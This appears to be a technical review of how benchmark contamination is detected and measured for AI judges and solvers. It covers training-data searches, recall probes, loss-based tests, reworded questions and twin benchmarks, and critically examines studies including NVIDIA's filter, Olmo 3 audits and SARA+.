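The checker also rates, from 0 to 4, how much unfair advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA removes a sample if it has one of the first four labels and a rating of at least 3.

Method leakage includes more than most people would call a seen question, and it might even lower a judge's accuracy. The correct answer for a movement to the left is the right lateral pterygoid, which is option E, the tempting wrong answer to the original question. A judge that had memorized the link between the wording and that muscle, but not the direction of the movement, could prefer the wrong response.

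NVIDIA tested the pipeline by altering every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways, from changing capital letters to translation, and counting how many it still found. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, word overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings alone 61.2% and the checker alone 87.5%. All three signals together found 97% of the paraphrases on Terminal-Bench and 93% on GPQA Diamond, but only 74% and 65% of the questions that a model had rewritten in more general terms. The checker wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. The pipeline may find fewer altered questions in real training data, because NVIDIA generated these alterations itself and the pipeline runs the checker only on pairs already flagged by word overlap or embeddings.

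On the real data, the pipeline found matches for 22 of 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. The matches covered a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of these matches were in Chinese, and some had an answer derived from the original one, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

The pipeline also matched 1,254 questions from MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions. That is about a tenth of MMLU-Pro, so if JudgeBench's 154 MMLU-Pro pairs were a random sample, about 16 of them would use a matched question. NVIDIA removed the matching samples before training, but a developer who collected the same material and used a weaker filter could have trained a judge on those samples.

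The pipeline compares only problem statements, so it would miss labelled pairs of responses, which are the most direct exposure for a reward model. Finding those pairs would require a separate search for the text of the responses.

### How much of Olmo 3's data matches in meaning

The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can check how well their filter worked. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of the model's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each question in two programming benchmarks, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and had a Gemini model check 100 of them. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the flagged pairs.

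A training text counted as a *semantic duplicate* if it posed the same task as the test question, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. By this definition, every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. The filters that developers normally use would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

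Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. This is strong evidence about the post-training data, which they searched in full, but weak evidence about the pretraining data, which they only sampled. A text that occurs once in the pretraining data has a 1% chance of being in their sample, and it would have to occur 69 times to have an even chance.

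The 100% figure for MBPP depends heavily on what counts as having seen a question. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in the training data that does this. Most large collections of Python code probably contain one. Training on it arguably exposes a model to the test question, but it also teaches the model ordinary Python.

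Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their checker missed some duplicates. But false alarms raise the rates, since one wrongly confirmed pair is enough to flag a question. If the checkers wrongly confirmed 1.4% of pairs, and their errors were independent, about 76% of questions would get at least one false duplicate in 100 comparisons. In a test on 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first checker wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, though the second should have caught some of these errors. A safer figure for CodeForces is 28%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches for those questions were duplicates.

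### Searching what a model writes

Researchers can search a model's output for test questions even if they can't search its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this for four *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and switched off the signals that normally stop it after its answer. The models then wrote more questions and answers in the same format, which the researchers compared with the rest of the test set. A test question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, all its options and its reference answer, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing.

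They tested 20 benchmarks, including HumanEval and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong, which they call the *Anti-Hack* score:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
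| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in the order of the test set and reproduced the misspelling "examble", which would be hard to do without having trained on the test set. This output is evidence both that the problems were in the training data and that the model memorised them, whereas a search of the training data can't show memorisation.

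The Anti-Hack score treats every question the researchers caught as one the model would have failed without the leak, so the drop in score is an upper limit on the inflation from those questions. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, but a version of ERNIE that had never seen the problems would surely have solved many of them.

The loss also depends on the matching rule. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but stores different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but matched the stored solution for only 6.1%, so its score there fell by about 6 points instead of 96.

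DeepSeek and Hy3 lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points on average, and even these figures are probably too high. More than a third of each loss comes from WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it, and the researchers say that these matches are not evidence of leakage. They conclude that the scores of strong base models don't depend on leaked tests. That seems right for leaks as blatant as ERNIE's, but a model can benefit from a question it has seen without reciting it in full. The researchers also warn that finding no matches does not prove that the data contains no test questions.

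The study tested all four models as solvers. A developer could train any of them further to make a judge, but the study did not test whether the memory would remain after that training or help the judge choose between two responses.

### Stand-ins for a closed judge's data

Many judges are closed models that outsiders can use only through a chat interface, which may not allow the continuation test. Researchers can still search a substitute for the training data, such as the open web or another developer's published corpus, and flag any questions they find there.

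Some of these flags will be wrong. The judge's developer may never have collected the page, may have finished training before it was published, or may have filtered it out, as NVIDIA did with the samples that matched MMLU-Pro. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were one team's mistake, so they are weak evidence of what any other team trained on.

A stand-in also misses questions that the judge did see. Developers of closed models may train on licensed books, users' conversations and synthetic rewrites that outsiders can't search. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's, partly because they are larger and partly because developers now rephrase text to get more of it. They caution that the few models with open data may not be representative.

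The HumanEval results suggest that training data can differ a lot between developers. HumanEval is public, so all four developers could have collected it, yet the share of it that their models reproduced ranged from 7% to 96%. Some of this difference may come from how much of their training data the models memorized.

Flagging questions the model hasn't seen and missing ones it has can partly cancel out in the total number flagged, but both errors still distort any comparison between flagged and unflagged questions. Suppose a judge has seen 30 of 100 questions, and gets 95% of those and 60% of the others right. A search of stand-in training data flags 40 questions, but only 20 of them are among the 30 the judge saw. The judge's accuracy is then 77.5% on the flagged questions and 65.8% on the rest, a gap of about 12 points, while the gap between seen and unseen questions is 35 points.

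### From a match to the score

A confirmed match in the final, filtered version of a judge's own training data shows that the data contained the question, and the answer too if the search matched it. It doesn't show whether this raised the judge's accuracy.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* put test questions into training data and found that models could forget them even after 144 repetitions when trained on more than five times as much data as recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a guideline for matching data to model size. Many modern models train on that much. The experiments measured solvers, but there is no obvious reason why a judge built from such a model would remember what the model had forgotten.

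*IronLLM* found contaminated samples both by matching runs of words and by comparing embeddings, but most benchmark scores changed little after decontamination. The model may not have retained the questions, or it may have been able to solve them without having seen them. The search may also have missed enough paraphrases that the "clean" comparison was still contaminated. A count of matches can't distinguish between these three explanations.

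## Asking the model whether it remembers the questions

When the training data are closed, researchers can test the model itself for signs that it remembers the benchmark. They have run most of these tests, or *recall probes*, on solvers. The four main kinds need different access to the model:

| Probe | What the researcher does | Access needed | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Gives the first half of a question and asks for the rest | Text output | The same prompt without the benchmark's name |
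| Quiz | Asks which of several versions is the original wording | A choice between options | The rate of lucky picks |
| Reconstruction | Hides the question, an option or a word and asks the model to restore it | Text output | The same task on unseen questions |
| Loss | Measures how probable the benchmark's text is according to the model | Token probabilities | Loss on similar unseen text |

Every probe needs a comparison because a knowledgeable model can often produce or recognise the wording of a question it has never seen.

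### Completing a question

For the jaw question, a completion probe might give the model "Which muscle is most active during a right" and check whether it continues with "lateral excursion of the mandible". This is the standard dental term, so a model could supply it without having seen the question. Researchers therefore often run the probe twice, with and without the benchmark's name in the prompt. If the name helps the model reproduce the text, the model probably saw the text as part of that benchmark.

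Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran both versions of the prompt on twelve models with 180 medical exam questions. They scored the completions with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. The average was 22.4 with the benchmark's name and 22.3 without it. Of the 2,160 completions for each prompt, only 10 were nearly verbatim with the name and 4 without it, which also counts against memorization that doesn't depend on the name. This is good evidence that the models could not recite the questions, but they may still have remembered the gist of a case and its answer.

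### Picking the original wording

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) uses a quiz to test whether models remember SARA, a 2020 benchmark of tax-law cases. Each question offers four versions of a case and "none of the above", and the model has to pick the version that appears in SARA.

A model that guesses evenly among five options is right 20% of the time, but many models favour certain positions. The researchers therefore first ran a quiz in which all four versions were paraphrases, to see how often each model picked each position without the original there. They then put the original in positions that the model picked less often than chance, and corrected the result with Cohen's kappa:

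$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model picks the original, and $p_e$ is how often it picked the same position when every option was a paraphrase. If a model picks position C 10% of the time in the first quiz and 64% of the time when the original is there, then $\kappa = (0.64 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.60$. This can be read as the model recognising 60% of the cases and picking C by chance in a tenth of the rest. On 100 cases, chance alone would give about 10 correct picks, with a standard deviation of 3, so it is very unlikely to produce 64.

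Kordjamshidi and colleagues report the lowest and highest kappa across positions. They also measured how often each model correctly decided whether a statement followed from a case, and how often it calculated the exact tax owed. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Quiz score | Statements | Tax amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 67.1–73.0% | 89.7% | 72.9% |
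| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57.0% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 85.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 83.5% | 10.4% |

Models with higher quiz scores tend to solve more cases, although GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the quiz and did better on both tasks. Kordjamshidi and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, so they also wrote new questions with changed numbers. Newer models may be both better at tax law and more exposed to SARA.

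The quiz scores may also be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the paraphrases, so the original is the only version that a language model did not write. A model could pick it out by its style without remembering it, and stronger models are probably better at this. The correction for position doesn't remove this effect, because the first quiz contains no original to pick out. Running the same quiz on newly written cases would show how much of the score comes from style.

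### Rebuilding a question from its choices

In their main probe, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the twelve models only the answer choices of 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks and asked them to write each question. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked whether each written question had the same meaning as the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% for the weakest model to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

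When the models answered the questions in the normal way, they averaged 88.4% correct on questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on questions they could not. The gap grew from 7.4 points to 14.5 when they answered without seeing the choices.

Memory could produce this gap, but so could difficulty, because an easy question is easier to answer and its wording is easier to guess from the choices. Someone who reads a list of jaw muscles can guess that the question is about moving the jaw. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions and rated 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is fairly weak, because the prompt told the models to write a minimal question and not to invent patient details.

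Comparing different models on the same question is more informative because it holds the question's difficulty fixed. If memory helps, the models that can rebuild a question should answer it correctly more often than those that cannot. Nananukul and Kejriwal found almost no such difference. The odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no association, and it was not statistically distinguishable from 1. This suggests that the 7.4-point gap mostly reflects which questions are easy. However, the comparison would miss the benefit of memory on a question that all twelve models remembered equally well.

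Even if memory caused the whole gap, it would account for only 1.3 points of the overall score. The models averaged 82.3% on all the questions and 81.0% on those they could not rebuild. Inflation could still be larger if the models remembered answers to questions they failed to rebuild.

### Unusually low loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* on a text is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens, it is

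$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. Training on a text lowers its loss, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But stock phrases also have a low loss, even in questions the model hasn't seen.

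Some variants try to correct for this. Min-K% looks only at the least probable tokens, which should be hard to predict for a model that has not seen the text. The Zlib ratio compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a third variant, CoDeC, which measures the loss on each question twice, once alone and once after another example from the same benchmark. The extra example usually helps a model that has not seen the benchmark, because it reveals the style and format. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of questions on which the extra example makes the model's predictions worse.

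Zawalski and colleagues tested these methods on models with known training data. They measured how often a method gave a seen dataset a more suspicious score than an unseen one, where guessing would achieve 50%:

| Method | Seen dataset ranked above unseen |
|---|---|
| Plain loss | 75.7% |
| Min-K% | 78.5% |
| Zlib ratio | 89.6% |
| CoDeC | 99.9% |

CoDeC's result is impressive, but it applies to whole datasets. When the researchers trained a model on some questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, the model's CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen. They acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since similar material can have the same effect. CoDeC could therefore suggest that a judge is familiar with a benchmark's style, but it could not identify which questions the judge had seen.

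Nananukul and Kejriwal describe another loss test, which compares the probability a model assigns to a whole benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, that order is no more likely than any shuffle to get the highest probability. Against 99 random shuffles, it would rank first only 1% of the time by chance. A positive result shows that the model has seen the questions in that order, but the test would miss a model that saw them only on scattered web pages.

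Closed models often don't reveal the token probabilities that all these tests require. For this reason, Nananukul and Kejriwal could not run a loss test and used the completion probe instead. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a probe for questions seen during later training. The researcher has the model answer a question and then write an alternative response, and compares the model's token-by-token uncertainty in the two. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be repeating a memorised solution.

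### Two very different figures for MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) audited MMLU with a web search, a rewording test and a reconstruction probe. They took 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B as solvers.

For the web search, they entered the start of each question into a search engine and examined the top five snippets. They flagged a question if the snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This flagged 13.8% of the questions.

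For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of about 100 other questions, an ordinary paraphrase and one that described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. A model that had memorised the wording would lose accuracy like this, but indirect descriptions also add a reasoning step that could make the questions harder for any model. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5 points instead of 7.

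The reconstruction probe had two tasks. In one, the researchers hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and counted its guess as a success if it shared at least half the words of the hidden text. In the other, they hid the longest word in the question and required an exact match. They flagged a question if the model succeeded at either task, and on average flagged 72.5% of the questions.

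Much of the difference between 13.8% and 72.5% arises because the web search required two signs of exposure, while the reconstruction probe required only one. GPT-4o restored 37.6% of the options and 62.1% of the words, and succeeded at one or both tasks on 72.9% of the questions, so it succeeded at both on $37.6 + 62.1 - 72.9 = 26.8\%$. If the audit had required both, it would have flagged an average of about 25% of the questions for the five models other than DeepSeek-R1, which never restored a hidden word.

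GPT-4o's successes on the two tasks also overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. It succeeded at both on 26.8% of the questions, compared with the $0.376 \times 0.621$, or 23.3%, expected if the successes were independent. The overlap should be larger if both tasks mainly detected memory of the same questions.

Good guessing probably explains many of the successes. In the short version of the jaw question, the longest word is "excursion", and a model with enough dental knowledge could restore it from "a right lateral ___ of the mandible". The audit puts the chance of a lucky match at about 0.002%, but this assumes the model draws a word at random from a large vocabulary. That figure is far too low for a language model, which is trained largely to predict missing words. The option task is also easy to pass by guessing. If the hidden option is "right lateral pterygoid" and the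 model outputs "right medial pterygoid", two of the three words match and the question is flagged. The audit didn't run the same tests on unseen questions, so it can't show how much of the 72.5% is guessing.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement problem. It partly restored 76.6% of the hidden options, more than any other model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it memorised the content of the questions without their wording. But in the rewording test, it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, implausibly close to the 25% expected from guessing for such a capable model. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program treated that reasoning as the answer, it would find many matching words but no exact matches, and it would often miss the chosen letter.

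Reddy M and Karmakar put more weight on the fact that the methods rank the subject areas in the same order:

| Subject area | Flagged by web search | Hidden option partly restored |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional subjects | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 10.3% | 38.0% |

Two unrelated rankings of four areas would match completely one time in 24, so the agreement is probably not an accident. But the web search flagged 16 of 126 professional questions and 12 of 99 in the social sciences, and one fewer flagged professional question would have reversed the order of those two areas. The paper says that all three methods agree, but the rewording test doesn't support the ranking. That test included no social science questions, and the average drop was smallest in science and mathematics, at about 9 points,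 compared with 11 in the humanities and 20 in law.

Even solid agreement between the two methods would not show that the models had memorised the questions, because questions with standard wording are easier both to find on the web and to restore by guessing. If science questions use more standard wording, both methods would rank science first even for a model that had seen none of the questions.

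The audit also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 points. The researchers did not measure this increase but calculated it by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, so the result would be the same even if the models did no better on the flagged questions than on the rest.

### Jev, a model built for judgments

Most recall probes would not work on Jev, a closed model that TypeSafe AI sells for small decisions such as moderating messages, checking claims and scoring responses against a rubric. Jev chooses from a list of options, places an item on a scale, or gives the probability that a statement is true. It writes no text, so it can't complete or rebuild a question. A loss test needs probabilities for the words of the question, and Jev gives them only for its answers.

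Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, looked for indirect evidence of contamination. They expected Jev to struggle with MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects, because it answers without writing out any steps and TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Instead, it did better on those subjects than on the others, unlike two open models that answered the same questions:

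| MMLU questions | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| Calculation-heavy subjects | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Calculation-heavy, options moved to new letters | 94.3% | 74.4% | 55.1% |
| Calculation-heavy, question hidden | 31.5% | 35.1% | 30.4% |

On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, Jev showed the expected pattern, with 81.4% on calculation-heavy subjects and 84.9% on the rest.

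The last two rows of the table test for simple kinds of memory. If Jev had memorised which letter was correct, moving the options would have lowered its accuracy. If it had linked each set of options to an answer, it would have done well without the question. Neither happened. But a model that has memorised questions together with their answers still needs the question to recall the answer, so it would produce the same results as a model that can do the calculations. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation but say they can't confirm it without the training data. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, but they leave that to future work.

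This is rare evidence about a model built for judging, but in these tests Jev worked as a solver, choosing among four exam answers rather than comparing two written responses. The evaluation also covered rubric scoring, on which Jev was about level with Qwen or slightly behind, but the contamination checks covered only exam questions. A quiz would suit a model like Jev because it only requires picking an option.

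### From recall to a verdict

Recall probes are unreliable even as tests of exposure. *TRACER* (2026), a study of code models, notes that methods based on a model's behaviour often separate contamination from generalisation poorly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues systematically reviewed 55 studies and found no detection method that is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) summarise the review in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and infer that researchers can rarely rule contamination out.

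For a judge, there is also a gap between recalling a question and using that memory to reach a verdict. If the judge is choosing between I (correct) and E in the jaw example, a completion probe could mislead the researcher in several ways:

| What the judge has retained | Likely result of the probe | Effect of memory on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The question's wording, but not its answer | Positive | Little or none |
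| The link between the question and I, but not the exact wording | Negative | May favour the correct response |
| The question and answer, but with training not to recite test material | Negative | May favour the correct response |
| General knowledge of jaw anatomy, but not the question | Positive if it guesses the wording | None |

The second row is especially relevant to judges because they usually have the correct answer in front of them and only need to recognise it. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the solvers' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they answered without the choices. Elimination and guessing explain some of this drop, but the drop also shows how much easier it is to pick a correct answer than to produce one. Recognition can also reveal exposure that recitation misses. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a study of tabular datasets, found that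 completion probes were generally more sensitive than recognition probes. But recognition still gave a signal for the larger models on the Titanic dataset, even though an earlier method had found that models could reconstruct almost none of its rows.

Reward models that return only a score can't recite benchmark questions. A researcher can instead probe the language model that the developer started from, but later training may have caused the reward model to memorize more questions or weakened the signals that a probe detects. A negative result for the original model therefore doesn't rule out that the reward model has seen the questions.

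The same-question comparison from the medical study could help show whether recall makes judges more accurate. A researcher could run a probe on several judges, have them all judge the same pairs of responses, and check whether the judges that recall a question are right about it more often than those that don't. None of these studies did this, so their evidence on whether recall raises accuracy comes from solvers.

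## Comparing accuracy on old, altered and new questions

Recall probes test whether a model remembers a question, but not how much the memory raises its score. Researchers estimate that increase by comparing the model's accuracy on the original benchmark with its accuracy on questions it is less likely to have seen. They can reword the old questions, write a new set to match them, or use questions that appeared after the model's *cutoff*, the date at which its training data end.

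With $A$ for measured accuracy, $u$ for accuracy without exposure and $I = A - u$ for inflation, the drop from old to new questions is

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = I_{\text{old}} - I_{\text{new}} + (u_{\text{old}} - u_{\text{new}})$$

If the model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on the new ones, the drop is 8 points. It equals inflation only if the two sets are equally hard and memory doesn't help with the new one. If the new questions are 3 points harder, inflation is 5 points. If they are equally hard but memory still adds 2 points to the new score, inflation on the old questions is 10. Each comparison needs its own version of these assumptions:

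| Comparison | What must hold for the drop to equal inflation |
|---|---|
| Reworded against original | The new wording is no harder, and memory of the original doesn't help with it |
| New twin against old benchmark | The twin is equally hard, and the model hasn't seen it |
| After against before the cutoff | Questions stay equally hard over time, and the later ones need no knowledge from after the cutoff |

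### Rewording the questions

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, ran this comparison on judges. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways, from paraphrases to typing errors, and tested ten leading reward models. They also trained a reward model of their own, for which they report the effect of paraphrasing separately. A Llama model paraphrased both the prompt and the responses:

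| RewardBench section | Original accuracy | Drop after paraphrasing | Average drop after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

The drops of 5 to 12 points in the paraphrase column don't measure how much having seen the questions inflated the judge's accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained this model on a separate set of open-ended conversations, so it probably didn't learn RewardBench's labelled pairs from that data. They interpret the drops in general as brittleness and overfitting. A paraphrase can also make the judging task harder, for example by smoothing over the flaw in the worse response. Separating these effects would require paraphrasing a second set of items that the judge has certainly not seen, and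 subtracting the drop on that set.

Some of the other changes measure something besides memory. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%, but a judge can learn to prefer boxes without remembering any of the questions. Several changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, which the loss of memorized answers can't explain.

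Paraphrasing the questions can leave solvers' accuracy almost unchanged. Kordjamshidi and colleagues paraphrased 172 tax-law questions from SARA that require no arithmetic, and the average accuracy of twelve models went from 88.8% to 88.2%. The models evidently didn't depend on the exact wording, but they could still have memorized the cases, because a paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged. Rewording did lower scores in the MMLU audit, but that may be because it made the questions harder.

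### Tax cases with new numbers

Changing the questions so that their correct answers change is a stronger test. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore built SARA+, new versions of SARA with different numbers in the cases, the tax rules, or both. A language model changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, and a logic program recalculated the correct answers. The prompt included the applicable rules, so the solvers didn't need to remember them.

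The solvers had two tasks that involve arithmetic, with about 100 questions each. They decided whether a statement about the tax owed was true, and they calculated the exact tax themselves:

| Solver | Statements, original | Statements, new cases | Statements, new cases and rules | Amounts, original | Amounts, new cases and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 74% |
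| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 75% | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 83% | 85% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| Average of twelve | 93.2% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 58.3% | 49.6% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflated the original scores. They point out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which recognised the fewest original cases in the quiz, also had the smallest drops in accuracy on the statements.

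Accuracy may have dropped on the statements partly because the new false ones were harder to reject. The researchers made them by changing the correct tax by only 1–5%, and they don't show that the original false statements were equally close. If the correct tax is $14,000, a rough estimate is enough to reject $20,000, but rejecting $14,400 takes a nearly exact calculation.

GPT-5's result is also odd. With new cases and rules, it was less accurate than GPT-4o on the statements (73% against 80%), although it calculated 74% of the altered amounts exactly and GPT-4o only 15%. If the only cause were that GPT-5 could no longer rely on memory, it would have to be worse than GPT-4o at checking tax statements without that help, which is hard to believe. The rules it remembered may have interfered with the new ones, or the new statements may have some other feature that makes them harder for stronger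 models.

The amounts task is better evidence because it has no false statements. The average fell by 8.7 points, and GPT-5's score by 6. On about 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce a 6-point change in one model's score. New numbers can also make different rules apply, so the comparison still assumes that the old and new questions are equally difficult. When GPT-5 only translated the statement cases into a program and left the reasoning to a solver program, it scored 95% on all four versions. The new cases were therefore no harder to read, though they may have been harder to calculate.

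### Writing a twin benchmark

A model can rely less on memory when all the questions are new, but it is harder to show that they are as difficult as the old ones. An early example is GSM1k, a set of new problems modeled on GSM8k, OpenAI's 2021 collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. From 2,108 initial problems, the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

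People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GSM1k was therefore probably no harder than GSM8k, yet some solvers scored up to 8 points lower on it. Scores dropped consistently in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

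Seen questions explained only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data and almost no drop. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about the correct reasoning. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on GSM8k. The drop on a twin includes all these effects, so it can exceed the inflation from seen questions even if the two sets are equally hard.

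Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for a twin. They rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, the benchmark about common misconceptions, and accepted the new set only after four tests had failed to tell it from the old one:

| Test | Result for the rebuilt set |
|---|---|
| Do models older than TruthfulQA score the same on both sets? | Gaps of 1.2 to 3.3 points, within the margins of error |
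| Can a trained classifier tell the sets apart? | 53.7% correct, against 50% by chance |
| Can people find the new question among three? | 31.3% correct, against 33.3% by chance |
| Are the questions in each set about equally similar to one another? | No significant difference |

Some of the 20 solvers tested scored as much as 16 points lower on the rebuilt set. GPT-4 dropped by 11.1 points and GPT-3.5 by 13.1, whereas GSM1k showed no such large drops for closed models from leading developers.

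Haimes and colleagues also applied their tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. The classifier distinguished these problems from GSM8k problems slightly better than chance, and the similarity test also found a difference. This weakens the claim that GSM1k was a perfect match for GSM8k, though such tests can detect differences in style that don't affect difficulty.

Their difficulty test has two limitations. For one of the three older models, the gap had an uncertainty of 8 points, half the largest drop they reported. Older models are also weak, and weak models can get the same score on question sets of very different difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a primary-school pupil two mathematics exams, one of which includes university questions. The pupil may score the same on both, because every question beyond primary level is too hard for them.

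A twin also becomes unreliable once its questions could be in a model's training data. Haimes and colleagues consider theirs valid only for models with a training cutoff before January 2024, when parts of it began to appear online. The GSM1k team promised to publish its problems by June 2025 at the latest. The training data for a judge built today may include both sets.

### Questions from after the cutoff

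An easier way to get unseen questions is to use ones published after the model's training cutoff. Many researchers have taken lower accuracy on these than on earlier questions as a sign that the earlier ones leaked into the training data. LiveCodeBench, for example, showed such a drop for several models.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found that the drop depends heavily on how researchers write the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to a preprint server between May 2023 and June 2025. They used o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions with a single correct answer that take at least five steps to solve. A second model removed trivial and duplicate questions, and people then rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690. This left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months.

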